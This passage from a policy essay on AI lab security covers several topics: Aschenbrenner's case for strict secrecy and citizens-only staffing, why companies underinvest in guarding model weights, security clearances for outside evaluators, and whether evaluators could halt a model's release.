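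Aschenbrenner's comparison overstates what security would achieve, because China does not get everything now and would still get some of it under good security. A citizens-only rule for all technical staff would also slow research by far more than 10 percent in its first year, if the staffing example is roughly right. Some of the excluded researchers might go to work in China and take what they know with them. The paper that warns about Cold War secrecy supports very strict security for an American-led AI project, but predicts that it would hurt recruitment and severely slow research. Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for measures that affect few people, such as limiting who can copy the weights.

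Supporters make a good argument that companies left to protect themselves will tend to spend too little on security. A company loses money if a spy steals its model, but it does not suffer all the harm if a foreign army or a terrorist group then uses the model. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government share the cost of security or require every company to meet the same standard, so that the most careful ones don't fall behind.

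The usual answer to the worry about oversight is to give outside evaluators security clearances, as the government does for the staff of the safety board that oversees nuclear weapons plants. The evaluators could then test secret models and tell the public as much as security allowed.

To govern AI development through clearances, the government would have to start clearing experts early. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most American experts on AI security work outside government, and that current hiring and clearance procedures could not bring enough of them in quickly during a crisis. Officials could clear a reserve of evaluators in advance, but under existing policy they must first show that each person needs access.

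A cleared evaluator who found a serious flaw in an AI model would also need the power to stop its release. The nuclear weapons safety board lacks a comparable power. If the company had no government contract, AI evaluators could only advise it unless Congress passed a law giving them or a regulator the power to stop a release.
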